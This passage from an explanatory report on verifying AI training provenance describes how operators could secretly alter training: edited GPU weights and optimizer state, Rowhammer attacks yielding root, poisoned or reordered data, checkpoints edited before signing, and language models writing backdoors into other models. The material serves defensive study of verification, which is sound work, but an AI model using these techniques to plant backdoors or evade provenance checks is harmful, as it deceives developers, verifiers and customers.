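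Soon after the podcast appeared, a website published a much more serious account, with the names of several people who had worked on the affected projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a video generator called Goku. They allege that the interference lasted from March to July 2024. They say that someone altered the installed copy of PyTorch so that worker processes shuffled their data using the current time as the seed instead of a shared seed. They also allege that the optimizer was changed, and that noise was added to the weights of a text-processing model LlamaGen used, while the weights kept their normal overall size.

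Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes further allegations from the same account, including code that enlarged the gradients while reporting normal values to the monitoring system. Z Finance warns that the account is one-sided and that the intern had not publicly answered the new details. No court is known to have ruled on them. Z Finance also says that the altered shuffling made the model train on some examples dozens of times, but independent shuffling would almost never do that in a single pass. If only one machine had the altered file, the change would have affected only that machine's share of the data.

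The former colleagues say that Goku's training at first broke down every day or two and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns monitoring it around the clock. In Z Finance's account, one machine out of about a hundred would produce abnormal values but pass its tests when engineers isolated it. On 30 July, someone found the altered PyTorch code on one machine. Its login records reportedly showed that only its owner and the intern had logged in. The next day, a colleague found suspicious code in the intern's personal directory.

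Boot attestation would not have helped under either account, because neither stopping another person's job nor replacing part of PyTorch changes a boot component. A run-time file log would probably not have helped much under the intern's account, except perhaps by recording the program he used, but it might have been quite useful under the former colleagues' account. PyTorch's official files have known digests, so a log that covered Python code could have identified the altered file as soon as a training job loaded it. Checking the text-processing model's digest against that of the published original could also have revealed the added noise, because a digest changes even when the weights' overall size does not. Someone would have had to collect and compare the digests, and to tell sabotage from the edits that research teams often make to their own libraries.

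If the former colleagues are right, a team with full access to its own machines needed months to find the cause, even though the runs kept failing. A developer who secretly changes its own training run would want the run to succeed, so its changes probably wouldn't cause such failures. It would also control its own login records, and login records are what reportedly pointed to the intern in this case.

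## What can an administrator change in GPU memory?

During training, the current version of the model exists only in GPU memory. Checkpoints on storage hold earlier versions. If an operator changes the weights in GPU memory, the digests of the training program, its libraries and the dataset stay the same.

A common arrangement, mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers for speed. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because rounding to 16 bits would lose many small updates. Together with Adam's two running averages, this takes 16 bytes per weight:

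| Contents | Bytes per weight | Size for 7 billion weights | What the program does with it at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB | Overwrites them from the 32-bit copy |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB | Replaces them |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 28 GB | Adjusts them slightly |
| Adam's average of recent gradients | 4 | 28 GB | Blends in the new gradient |
| Adam's average of recent squared gradients | 4 | 28 GB | Blends in the new squared gradient |

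The total is 112 GB, which is more than the 80 GB typically found on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. Many jobs therefore divide the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages among the workers. GPU memory also holds the current batch of data, intermediate results, the compiled code that the GPU runs, and page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory locations.

### How the host reaches this memory

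Outside NVIDIA's confidential mode, the host controls the GPU through a kernel driver. The driver allocates GPU memory, writes the page tables and keeps one process from reading another's data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as privileged on the GPU if it has abilities equivalent to the driver's, such as access to any part of GPU memory. An administrator with root access can replace the driver with a modified one if the server accepts new kernel modules. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver, and the *GPUBreach* researchers patched it to print the locations of the page tables.

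An operator may be able to change GPU memory without modifying the driver. The GPU connects to the processor over PCIe, the standard link for add-in cards, and makes some of its memory appear as a range of host addresses. Software with access to that range can read and write GPU memory much as it would main memory. On data-centre cards the range is often large enough to cover all of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA also supplies a debugger that can pause a GPU program and change its data.

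Other devices can write to GPU memory too. In a large cluster, network cards often place gradients from other servers directly into GPU memory, because sending them through the CPU would slow training. The host's software controls which regions a card may write to, so root can open a region to a transfer unrelated to the declared job.

An operator who has already added code to the training process needs none of this. The process owns its GPU memory, and PyTorch lets any code in the process assign new values to the weights.

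### Why no measurement covers it

The TPM holds only the digests that software sends it, and nothing in a normal boot or training job sends it digests of the weights.

Attesting the GPU's firmware would not close this gap. NVIDIA's recent GPUs contain a small processor that runs trusted firmware to start the card and manage its resources. Even genuine firmware has to let the driver write to GPU memory to load a model or a batch of data. The firmware's digest is the same whether the host has loaded the declared weights or replaced them.

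Even if someone hashed the weights during training, a verifier would have trouble checking the digests. A job that takes one step every five seconds for 42 days takes about 726,000 steps, and the weights have a different digest after each one. The verifier could learn the expected digests only by repeating the training, which might not give exactly the same numbers even with the same program and data. Firmware is easier to check because its manufacturer can publish the expected digest in advance.

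### How little has to change

The standard 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. For ordinary values, a number is:

```
(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)
```

Here s is the sign bit, e is the exponent as a whole number from 1 to 30, and m is the mantissa as a whole number from 0 to 1,023. For 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2^15, which is 32,768. The other bits matter much less:

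| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most weights in a neural network are well below 1 in size, so their top exponent bit is 0. In the 16-bit format FP16, flipping that bit usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or "not a number", a code for an undefined result. Many large training jobs now use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, and the same flip there turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

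In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured how one such bit flip affects a working model. They used Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in nearby rows and flips bits there. The attacker does not need write access to the affected memory. In their setting, the attacker has an ordinary account and shares a GPU with the victim. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, they found eight bits they could flip across four memory banks, after about 30 hours of testing per bank.

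They tried four of those flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each model and each flip, they made 50 attempts, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. Two of the flips fell on the top exponent bit. One reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other to 0.02%. The dataset has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. The other two flips fell on mantissa bits and never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

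The worst of 50 attempts greatly exaggerates the effect of a single random flip. For one of the harmful flips, the worst result, averaged across the models, was a loss of about 20% of the original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. An operator with write access can choose which weight to change instead of relying on luck.

A ruined model is also easy to notice. A developer hiding something about its training would want a change that leaves ordinary performance alone, and an older experiment is closer to that. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) altered running models so that they gave a chosen answer whenever the input contained a particular mark, called a trigger. The attacker had root and overwrote weights in the memory of a running process that used TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The weights were in the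 process's own address space on the host, not in GPU memory.

The researchers calculated the new values beforehand. They added the trigger to copies of some training examples, labelled those copies with the answer they wanted, and found the weights that mattered most for learning the new behaviour. Then they retrained only those weights. Calculating the values requires a copy of the model and some suitable data, which a developer already has for its own model.

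The largest test used an image classifier with about 46 million weights and a trigger of a few pixels to mark images. Changing 1,000 weights, about 0.002% of the total, made the model label 92.79% of the marked images as dogs, up from 9.89%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.01% to 92.15%. Changing up to 1,000 weights in every layer worked better, with 98.53% success on marked images and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary ones. With only 1% of the training data, a change of that size still achieved 93.48% success and 91.34% accuracy.

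An auditor who ran only the standard accuracy test might attribute a drop of one to three points to ordinary variation between runs. The experiment showed that root could install a specific hidden behaviour by changing very few numbers, though the models are small by current standards and the percentages may not carry over to large language models.

### Changing the GPU's code

Compiled code in GPU memory can be altered as readily as the weights. In another GPUBreach experiment, Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in the loaded copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while PyTorch was using it to run image classifiers. The five models they tested had accuracies between 57% and 80% before the change and about 0.1% after it. Running times changed by less than 7%.

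The researchers searched the library's 5,436 candidate branches, which are points where a program can take one of two paths, for one that would damage every model when altered. They altered 1,000 at random in 24 hours and found none. A systematic search then found one in under two hours.

The researchers call this change stealthier than altering weights because users can't normally inspect the code loaded on a GPU. The library's file would keep its digest, as it would after a change to the training process's own memory, and the model's weights would also be correct. In a training job, a similar change could affect every gradient calculation until the process reloaded the library. However, the experiment only made models fail. It would probably be harder to find an instruction that an administrator could alter to steer training in a useful direction without disrupting it.

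### What later training does to an edit

*GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *Live Trojan Attacks* all altered models that had finished training. Such a model keeps an edited weight until someone reloads the model. In a training job, the next update starts from the edited weight, and later updates may erase the edit or build on it.

As with an altered gradient, an edit lasts longest where the declared loss is nearly flat. A simple case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that near a weight's best value w*, the loss is (a/2)(w − w*)², where a measures how sharply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is then a(w − w*). If the operator adds δ to the weight, the part of the edit that remains after t steps of plain SGD is:

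```
δ_t = δ(1 − ηa)^t
```

At a learning rate η of 0.1, about 0.6% of the edit remains after 100 steps if a = 0.5, and about 90% remains after 10,000 steps if a = 0.0001.

A hidden trigger could last because the declared data contains no marked examples to train the behaviour away. But the same weights also process ordinary inputs, and the loss of accuracy in the 2020 experiment suggests that further training on ordinary data would work against at least some of the changes to them. Costales and colleagues did not test this. If the operator makes the edit just before the job saves its final weights, no later steps can undo it.

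The formula is only a rough guide because real networks have many weights that depend on one another. A large edit can also permanently change the course of training. A value such as 32,768 would more likely cause a sudden jump in the loss. An infinite or undefined value can spread to every worker when they average their gradients, and engineers would usually respond by restoring an earlier checkpoint.

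The effect also depends on which values the operator edits. In the arrangement described earlier, a changed 16-bit weight lasts for one step, because the program then overwrites it from the 32-bit copy, but it can still affect that step's gradient. A changed gradient also lasts for one step and has the same effect as the vector d that an altered worker adds before averaging. A change to the 32-bit weights carries forward to later steps.

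Comparing the workers' copies would detect an edit on one GPU if every worker keeps a full set of 32-bit weights. If the job divides those weights among the workers, each worker updates its own part and sends the result to the rest. The edit then reaches every GPU at the next step, and the copies match.

Edits to the optimizer's state are less direct. Leaving out some minor corrections, Adam updates a weight like this:

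```
w_new = w_old − ηm/(√v + ε)
```

Here m is the running average of recent gradients, v is the running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the operator multiplies v by 10,000 for one group of weights, √v grows by a factor of about 100. Those weights then change at about a hundredth of their normal speed, even though the operator has not edited them directly.

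The effect wears off as new gradients enter the average. If the gradients stay the same size, v takes about 9,200 steps to fall to twice its proper value with a common setting that keeps 99.9% of v at each step. It takes about 180 steps with a setting of 95%, which is common for large language models. A checkpoint saved during this time would contain the inflated averages, but a verifier who examined only the weights and not the optimizer's state would miss them.

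### How an outsider can become root

People outside the developer's own staff might also use these powers. In two papers from 2026, researchers used an ordinary account that could run GPU programs to gain root on the host.

In GPUBreach, the attacker uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in the GPU's page tables. If the damaged entry points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite the translations and gain access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' models. Lin and colleagues then used the GPU to attack the host. They assumed that the server's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on. The GPU must still be able to write messages for its driver, and the driver did not check some of those messages properly. False values in them made the driver write outside the intended area of kernel memory, and Lin and colleagues used this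 error to obtain root.

The researchers demonstrated the whole attack on an RTX A6000 with its error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the hardware can repair small errors. It is optional on this card, and turning it on reduces available memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10%. They found two cloud companies that left it off by default. The attack did not work with ECC on. They also assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other means. The attack on the driver worked on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and NVIDIA could block that part by making the driver check what it receives from the GPU.

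*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC on the A6000. Earlier attacks spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor accesses the rows that cause bit flips far more often than the decoys. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and up to 378,000 on a related card, the A5000.

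With so many flips, two or three sometimes land close together. The ECC on these cards appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes. It corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three can look like a single error, which the hardware then corrects wrongly. In tests on four banks of the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers recorded 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error. They judged the silent error and 26 of the detected ones usable for an attack.

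After a detected error, the GPU's programs kept running for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. On a host with its IOMMU off, which is common on Ubuntu, the researchers obtained root in less than one millisecond of that time. With the IOMMU on, they relied on the silent error, so the result for a fully protected server depends on one fault in one card. Finding usable faults took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. According to Lin and colleagues, two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had obtained root only with both protections off.

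These results apply more clearly to workstations than to the clusters that train the largest models. All four cards on which GPUThor flipped bits use GDDR6 memory and the same generation of NVIDIA chip. The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because the company renting them the other three did not let them switch it on. They found no flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in an H100, and GPUHammer found none on an A100, which also uses it. Better attacks may change this, as GPUThor did for ECC. For now, the risk is greatest for smaller training runs and for fine-tuning on shared workstation cards.

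An intruder with root can do everything described here without changing the boot PCRs, so an honest developer can still make a false provenance claim. The faults may leave traces, because NVIDIA's driver counts the errors that ECC corrects and logs the location of those it cannot correct. A sudden increase in either may reveal an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and an intruder with root can alter the logs on that server.

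ECC does not detect edits an operator makes to the weights through the driver. The hardware calculates new check bits on every memory write, so the edited value passes the error check.

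## How can the data used in training differ from the data that was hashed?

An operator who wants a model to learn something undeclared can change the data and leave the training program and weights alone. The program trains on whatever records reach it, and the boot PCRs again stay the same.

A developer that declares a dataset usually publishes a digest for it. Large datasets consist of many files, so the developer may hash each file, list the digests in a manifest and hash the manifest to get a single value. That value identifies the exact bytes in the files at the time of hashing. The GPU instead receives batches of numbers that other software has made from those bytes, often weeks later and on different machines.

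### From the published digest to the GPU

The training data files are usually on storage servers, and each training server may keep a copy of its part on a local disk. Root can edit a copy after the data is hashed. As with a library, root can also leave the declared files intact and direct the training program to a different copy.

Linux also keeps a copy of recently read file data in memory, called the page cache, and serves later reads from that copy. An operator who controls the kernel can alter the cached data without changing the original on disk. Someone who then removed the disk and hashed it elsewhere would not detect the change.

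Many datasets don't fit in main memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a paper on producing evidence about training, gives the example of the Pile, a text collection of more than 800 GB. Common training libraries handle such datasets by memory mapping, which makes a file on disk look like part of the program's memory. The operating system fetches each part only when the program uses it. If the program first uses a record on day 30, that record has a check-to-use gap of at least 30 days. A run-time log like IMA's could hash each file when the program opens it, but the program may keep the file open for weeks, and the kernel may not detect a change made on a remote storage server.

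Language models work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer splits the text into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a number. Developers often do this once, before training, and save the result in new files. They may also remove damaged records, shorten long ones and join short ones into sequences of equal length. The digest of the original text doesn't cover the new files, so root can change them without changing the digest. A verifier who has the original text can repeat this processing, which takes far less computation than training, and compare the results, but only if the developer declares the tokenizer and every setting.

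Next, a sampler decides which records the model sees and when. It usually shuffles them and may draw on some sources more often than others. Giving a record a weight of zero removes it from training without deleting it from the dataset. A developer can also truthfully say they "shuffled the data" and mean different things. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* describes a search of public GitHub code that found about 10,800 files that shuffle records before grouping them into batches, and 290 that group them first. With the second method, the same records always stay together in a batch.

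Finally, worker processes prepare batches and hold them in main memory until the GPU needs them. Root can alter the batches there, or alter the code that loads them, just as it can alter any other part of a running process.

| Stage | What root can do to the records | Would hashing the declared files again detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared files on disk | Substitute, add, drop or reorder | Yes, unless the operator has restored them |
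| Choice of files | Substitute, add, drop or reorder, by using another copy | No |
| Page cache | Substitute | Only if the hashing program reads the altered cache |
| Tokenized files | Substitute, add, drop or reorder | No |
| Sampler | Repeat, drop or reorder | No |
| Batches in memory | Substitute, add, drop or reorder | No |

### How few documents are enough

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small substitution in a dataset of billions of words can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to give language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Their experiments were the largest of their kind at the time.

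They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

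Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and judged an increase of 50 to be a clear success.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest. The number of documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

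Gibberish is a narrow and fairly simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. One such model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

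It is less clear whether these backdoors would survive in a finished product. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost stopped working. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired its backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%. Attacks on larger models with more realistic later training are largely untested.

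The attacker in the study is an outsider who plants documents on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. A privileged operator can substitute 2,500 documents if 250 are not enough, and can also change the fine-tuning data, which is used after most of the training that might remove the backdoor. The study helps estimate how hard such a substitution would be to find by inspection. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. A verifier who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 substituted ones.

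Comparing digests would detect even one altered document, provided the verifier hashed the data the program actually used. But it would not detect poisoned documents that were already in the dataset when the developer first hashed it. The digests would match, and the provenance claim could still be true.

### The order of the data

Two runs can train on the same records and produce different models if the records come in a different order. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0.5. Records of type A pull it towards 0, records of type B pull it towards 1, and each record moves it half the remaining distance. Four A records followed by four B records leave the weight at about 0.94. With the B records first, it ends at about 0.06. If the two types alternate, starting with A, it ends at about 0.67.

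Real training takes much smaller steps. If each record moved the weight by 1% of the remaining distance, the order of eight records would hardly matter. But 400 A records followed by 400 B records would still leave the weight at about 0.98, while the reverse order would leave it at about 0.02. Random shuffling is extremely unlikely to produce such long blocks, but an operator who controls the sampler can create them deliberately.

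In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can disrupt or steer training by changing the order of the training data, without altering any record or the model's design. The attacker might do this through the file system, the disk, the sampler or the software that fetches data in advance. In tests on small image and text models, the researchers could stop a model from learning or teach it a behaviour of their choice. One maliciously ordered epoch (one pass through the dataset) could be enough to undo all of a model's earlier progress.

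A developer that wants a useful model has little reason to stop it learning, so the backdoor version is more relevant. The researchers worked out the gradient that examples containing a trigger would have produced, then selected ordinary examples whose combined gradient was similar. The model could learn to respond to a trigger that appeared nowhere in its training data, and a search of the dataset for suspicious records would find none. However, this method does more than reorder the data, because it can repeat some records and leave out others. Counting how often the program read each record could reveal it.

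Later results show smaller effects. In a 60,000-example training experiment in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker chose only which small group of examples the model saw first. All four versions of the attack lowered the model's accuracy after five epochs, but the model kept learning. The paper calls this a "modest availability effect".

Souly and colleagues offer some evidence from fine-tuning a larger model. They placed the same poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, at the end, or throughout. Spreading them throughout worked best. With 100 or more poisoned examples, placing them at the end worked about as well, but placing them at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed removed most of the backdoor. Placing them at the end also failed when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last steps were too small to teach the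 model much. The same examples could therefore produce a working backdoor or almost none, depending on the schedule.

These experiments show that a verifier who knows only the contents of a dataset can't work out what the model learned from it. The verifier would also need the order of the examples, or the seed and sampling code that determine it. The experiments moved poisoned examples around, so they don't show that reordering clean data could put a backdoor in a large language model, and no experiment described here has tested that.

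### Hashing each record as the program reads it

Hashing the data at the moment of use is one way to narrow the check-to-use gap. Some earlier systems hash whole files instead. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes signed records for every stage of a model's production and considers a service provider that poisons the training data. But Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that a whole-file hash leaves a gap when the program reads records from storage during the run.

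If the dataset fits in protected memory, the PAL\*M system loads all of it, hashes it once and uses only that copy. Otherwise, it hashes each record when the program reads it from disk.

The difficulty is to combine millions of record hashes into one value that a verifier can predict. The rule for extending a PCR would give a different result for every order, and a training program normally reads its records in random order. PAL\*M therefore uses an incremental multiset hash, a design that Dwaine Clarke and others published in 2003. A multiset is a collection in which items can repeat but have no order. The version in PAL\*M turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together. For one complete pass through a dataset of n records, the result is:

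```
MSH = h(r1 || 1) × h(r2 || 2) × … × h(rn || n)   mod q
```

Here r1 is the first record in the dataset, joined to its position number, or index. The function h turns this combination into a number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q, which keeps the product below q. "Incremental" means the program can update the product with one multiplication per record, without storing earlier records.

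For example, suppose a dataset has three records, A, B and C. Let q be 101, and suppose that h gives 17 for A with index 1, 29 for B with index 2, and 54 for C with index 3. These values of h and the others in the table are invented.

| What the program reads | Calculation | Result mod 101 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 × 29 × 54 | 59 |
| C, A, B | 54 × 17 × 29 | 59 |
| A, a substitute for B, C | 17 × 40 × 54 | 57 |
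| A and C only | 17 × 54 | 9 |
| A twice, then C | 17 × 17 × 54 | 52 |
| B when it asks for record 1, A when it asks for record 2, then C | 72 × 35 × 54 | 33 |

The first two results match because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. Substituting, dropping or repeating a record changes the result. In the last row, someone has swapped two records on the disk. The program hashes each record with the index it requested, so the swap changes the result even though all three records are present. With a prime as small as 101, an attacker could easily find other records that give 59. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, and finding a matching set would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently at that size.

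Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the cost on one server with an NVIDIA H100. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. They also timed the tokenizing of a hundredth of that dataset and the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions. These are the times when the program read the data from disk:

| Task | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
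|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |

The researchers report overheads of 37.64% for preprocessing and 5.61% for training, calculated as the extra time divided by the total time with PAL\*M. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task. This adds a lot to preprocessing, which takes about 4 milliseconds per record, but little to training GPT-2, which takes 43. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the training overhead was only 0.014%.

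The verifier also needs a value to compare with the result. A published SHA-256 digest won't match a multiset hash of the same data, so PAL\*M can produce separate evidence that both were computed from the same dataset. This took about six minutes for 1% of BookCorpus, and a developer would have to do it only once per dataset. PAL\*M can similarly link a tokenized dataset to the original text, since a digest of the raw files can't verify the tokenized data directly.

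PAL\*M would detect the backdoor method of Shumailov and colleagues if it repeated or dropped records, but not if the sampler only reordered them, because the multiset hash is the same for any order. PAL\*M also hashes the training configuration, which may help. If the configuration includes the random seed, a verifier with the sampling code could work out the order that the program should have used. The program could also keep an ordinary running hash of the records in the order it read them, which the verifier could check against the expected order.

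The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once, but large training runs often repeat some sources and use only part of others. For partial reading, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets someone check a single record against one digest for the whole dataset. With a billion records, each check takes about 30 hashes. A Merkle tree shows that a record belongs to the dataset but not how often the program used it, so the verifier would need a separate count. When training runs across many servers, their results can be multiplied together, but the researchers leave to future work what happens if a server is compromised.

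All these results assume that the hashing code runs where the host's operator cannot alter it. PAL\*M puts the code in a confidential VM and runs the GPU in confidential mode. The researchers used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to confirm that the operator could not forge the evidence under this assumption. On an ordinary server, someone with root access could make the program hash the declared record and then train on a different one, and the final value would still match the one the verifier expected.

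Even in a confidential VM, the verifier has to know what the training program does with a record after hashing it. A program that hashed every record but gave some of them no weight in the loss would still produce the correct hash.

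## What can happen to a checkpoint after it is written?

A checkpoint is easier to edit than a running model because it sits on storage as ordinary files, while the weights in GPU memory change every few seconds. Root can copy the files, edit the copies and replace the originals with them. This doesn't change the boot PCRs or the digests of the training program and the dataset.

The 42-day run of 726,000 steps described earlier would produce 726 checkpoints if it saved one every 1,000 steps, or about every 83 minutes. Usually only the last becomes the released model, and the developer may sign it. Whether that signature exposes an edit depends on when the operator makes the edit:

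| When the operator edits the checkpoint | Does the release signature expose the edit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the program writes it, before anyone hashes it | No | The signer hashes the edited file |
| After the signer hashes it, before the customer receives it | Yes | The file no longer matches the signed digest |
| After the program saves it, before the job resumes from it | No | The signer hashes only the later weights that grew out of the edit |

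Besides the weights and the optimizer's state, a training checkpoint often includes the step count and the job's position in the dataset, and the operator can edit all of them. Moving the dataset position forward makes a resumed job skip records without any change to the data files. Developers normally leave the optimizer's state, step count and dataset position out of a released model, so the model's signature doesn't cover them.

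### What a model signature asserts

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. NVIDIA has used the format for every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

The signing software hashes each model file, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs a manifest of the hashes with a private key. A customer checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files and compares those hashes with the manifest.

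The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides the claims that a developer might sign into three types. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives a property such as a test score. Each is made "as attested by identity A", so the signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim itself may be false. The coalition answers that customers can stop trusting a developer who signs a false claim. That gives developers a reason to be honest, provided someone can discover the falsehood.

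An OMS signature is a claim of integrity. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, its designers were still working out how to include details such as training data sources.

According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a model signature's guarantee runs from signing to verification. The documentation for the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, overstates this guarantee. It says a signature from a trusted identity shows that nobody has tampered with the model "after training", but the signer may hash the files hours or weeks after training ends. The Coalition warns that a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and it advises developers to sign as early as possible.

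### A valid signature on edited weights

Suppose Run C goes exactly as declared for 42 days, and the operator then edits the final checkpoint before the developer signs it. The digests are again invented four-character values.

| Time | Event | Digest of the weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Day 42, 14:00 | The training loop takes its last step | No file yet |
| Day 42, 14:05 | The program writes the final checkpoint | 6b2e, but nobody calculates it |
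| Day 42, 14:30 | The operator edits some of the weights | d904 |
| Day 42, 15:00 | The signing software hashes the file and signs the manifest | d904 |
| Day 50 | A customer downloads the file and verifies the signature | d904 |

The customer's check passes because the signed digest, d904, matches the released file. The training loop produced different weights, with the digest 6b2e, but nobody recorded that value, so the customer has nothing else to compare with d904. The boot quotes don't reveal the change either, since every server still reports 41c6.

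If someone at the download site had altered the file on day 45, the check would have failed. Model signing is well suited to cases like this, where the developer is honest but someone might alter the file before it reaches the customer. In Run C, however, the developer's own staff made the edit before the file was signed.

Recording signatures publicly doesn't change this. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training workflow obtain a short-lived certificate tied to its identity and that a public log record each signature. A company can then notice a model that a rogue employee has signed in its name. In Run C, however, the company's normal signing step signs the edited file, so the log contains only the expected entry. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the entry includes a timestamp, but it marks when the file was signed,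 not when training ended.

The Atlas system, which also collects signed records about training, has a threat model closer to Run C. Spoczynski and colleagues assume an adversary who wants a legitimate signature on a tampered model, so they require a signed record of every step that changes a model. They say model signing needs additional mechanisms to track a model's full history.

### What an edit can achieve

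An early demonstration came in 2023 from Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model with about six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a weight matrix W in this way:

```
W_new = W + u vᵀ
```

Here u and v are vectors, and u vᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. For an input k, the edit changes the matrix's output by (v·k)u, so the output hardly changes when v·k is close to zero. ROME chooses v to respond strongly to the subject of the chosen fact, and u to push the output towards the new answer. A related method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once, according to *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors.

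The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on the ToxiGen benchmark. This is limited evidence of stealth, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language and wouldn't normally ask about the moon landing. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest in the finding, since their company was preparing to launch a product for proving where models come from. Still, a benchmark can only detect a false fact if it asks about it.

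They uploaded the model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. A signature check against the real group's identity would have exposed the imitation, but it would not have caught the same edit if someone inside EleutherAI had made it before signing.

More recent work has used direct edits to install backdoors. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose language models a smaller model's weights and a written description of the backdoor to install. The five models could not run the smaller model, calculate its gradients or see examples of its task. All five succeeded with a small classifier of handwritten digits, and one successful edit changed only six numbers. GPT-6 Astra was the only one that also succeeded with a larger image classifier and with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct,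 a language model with 494 million weights.

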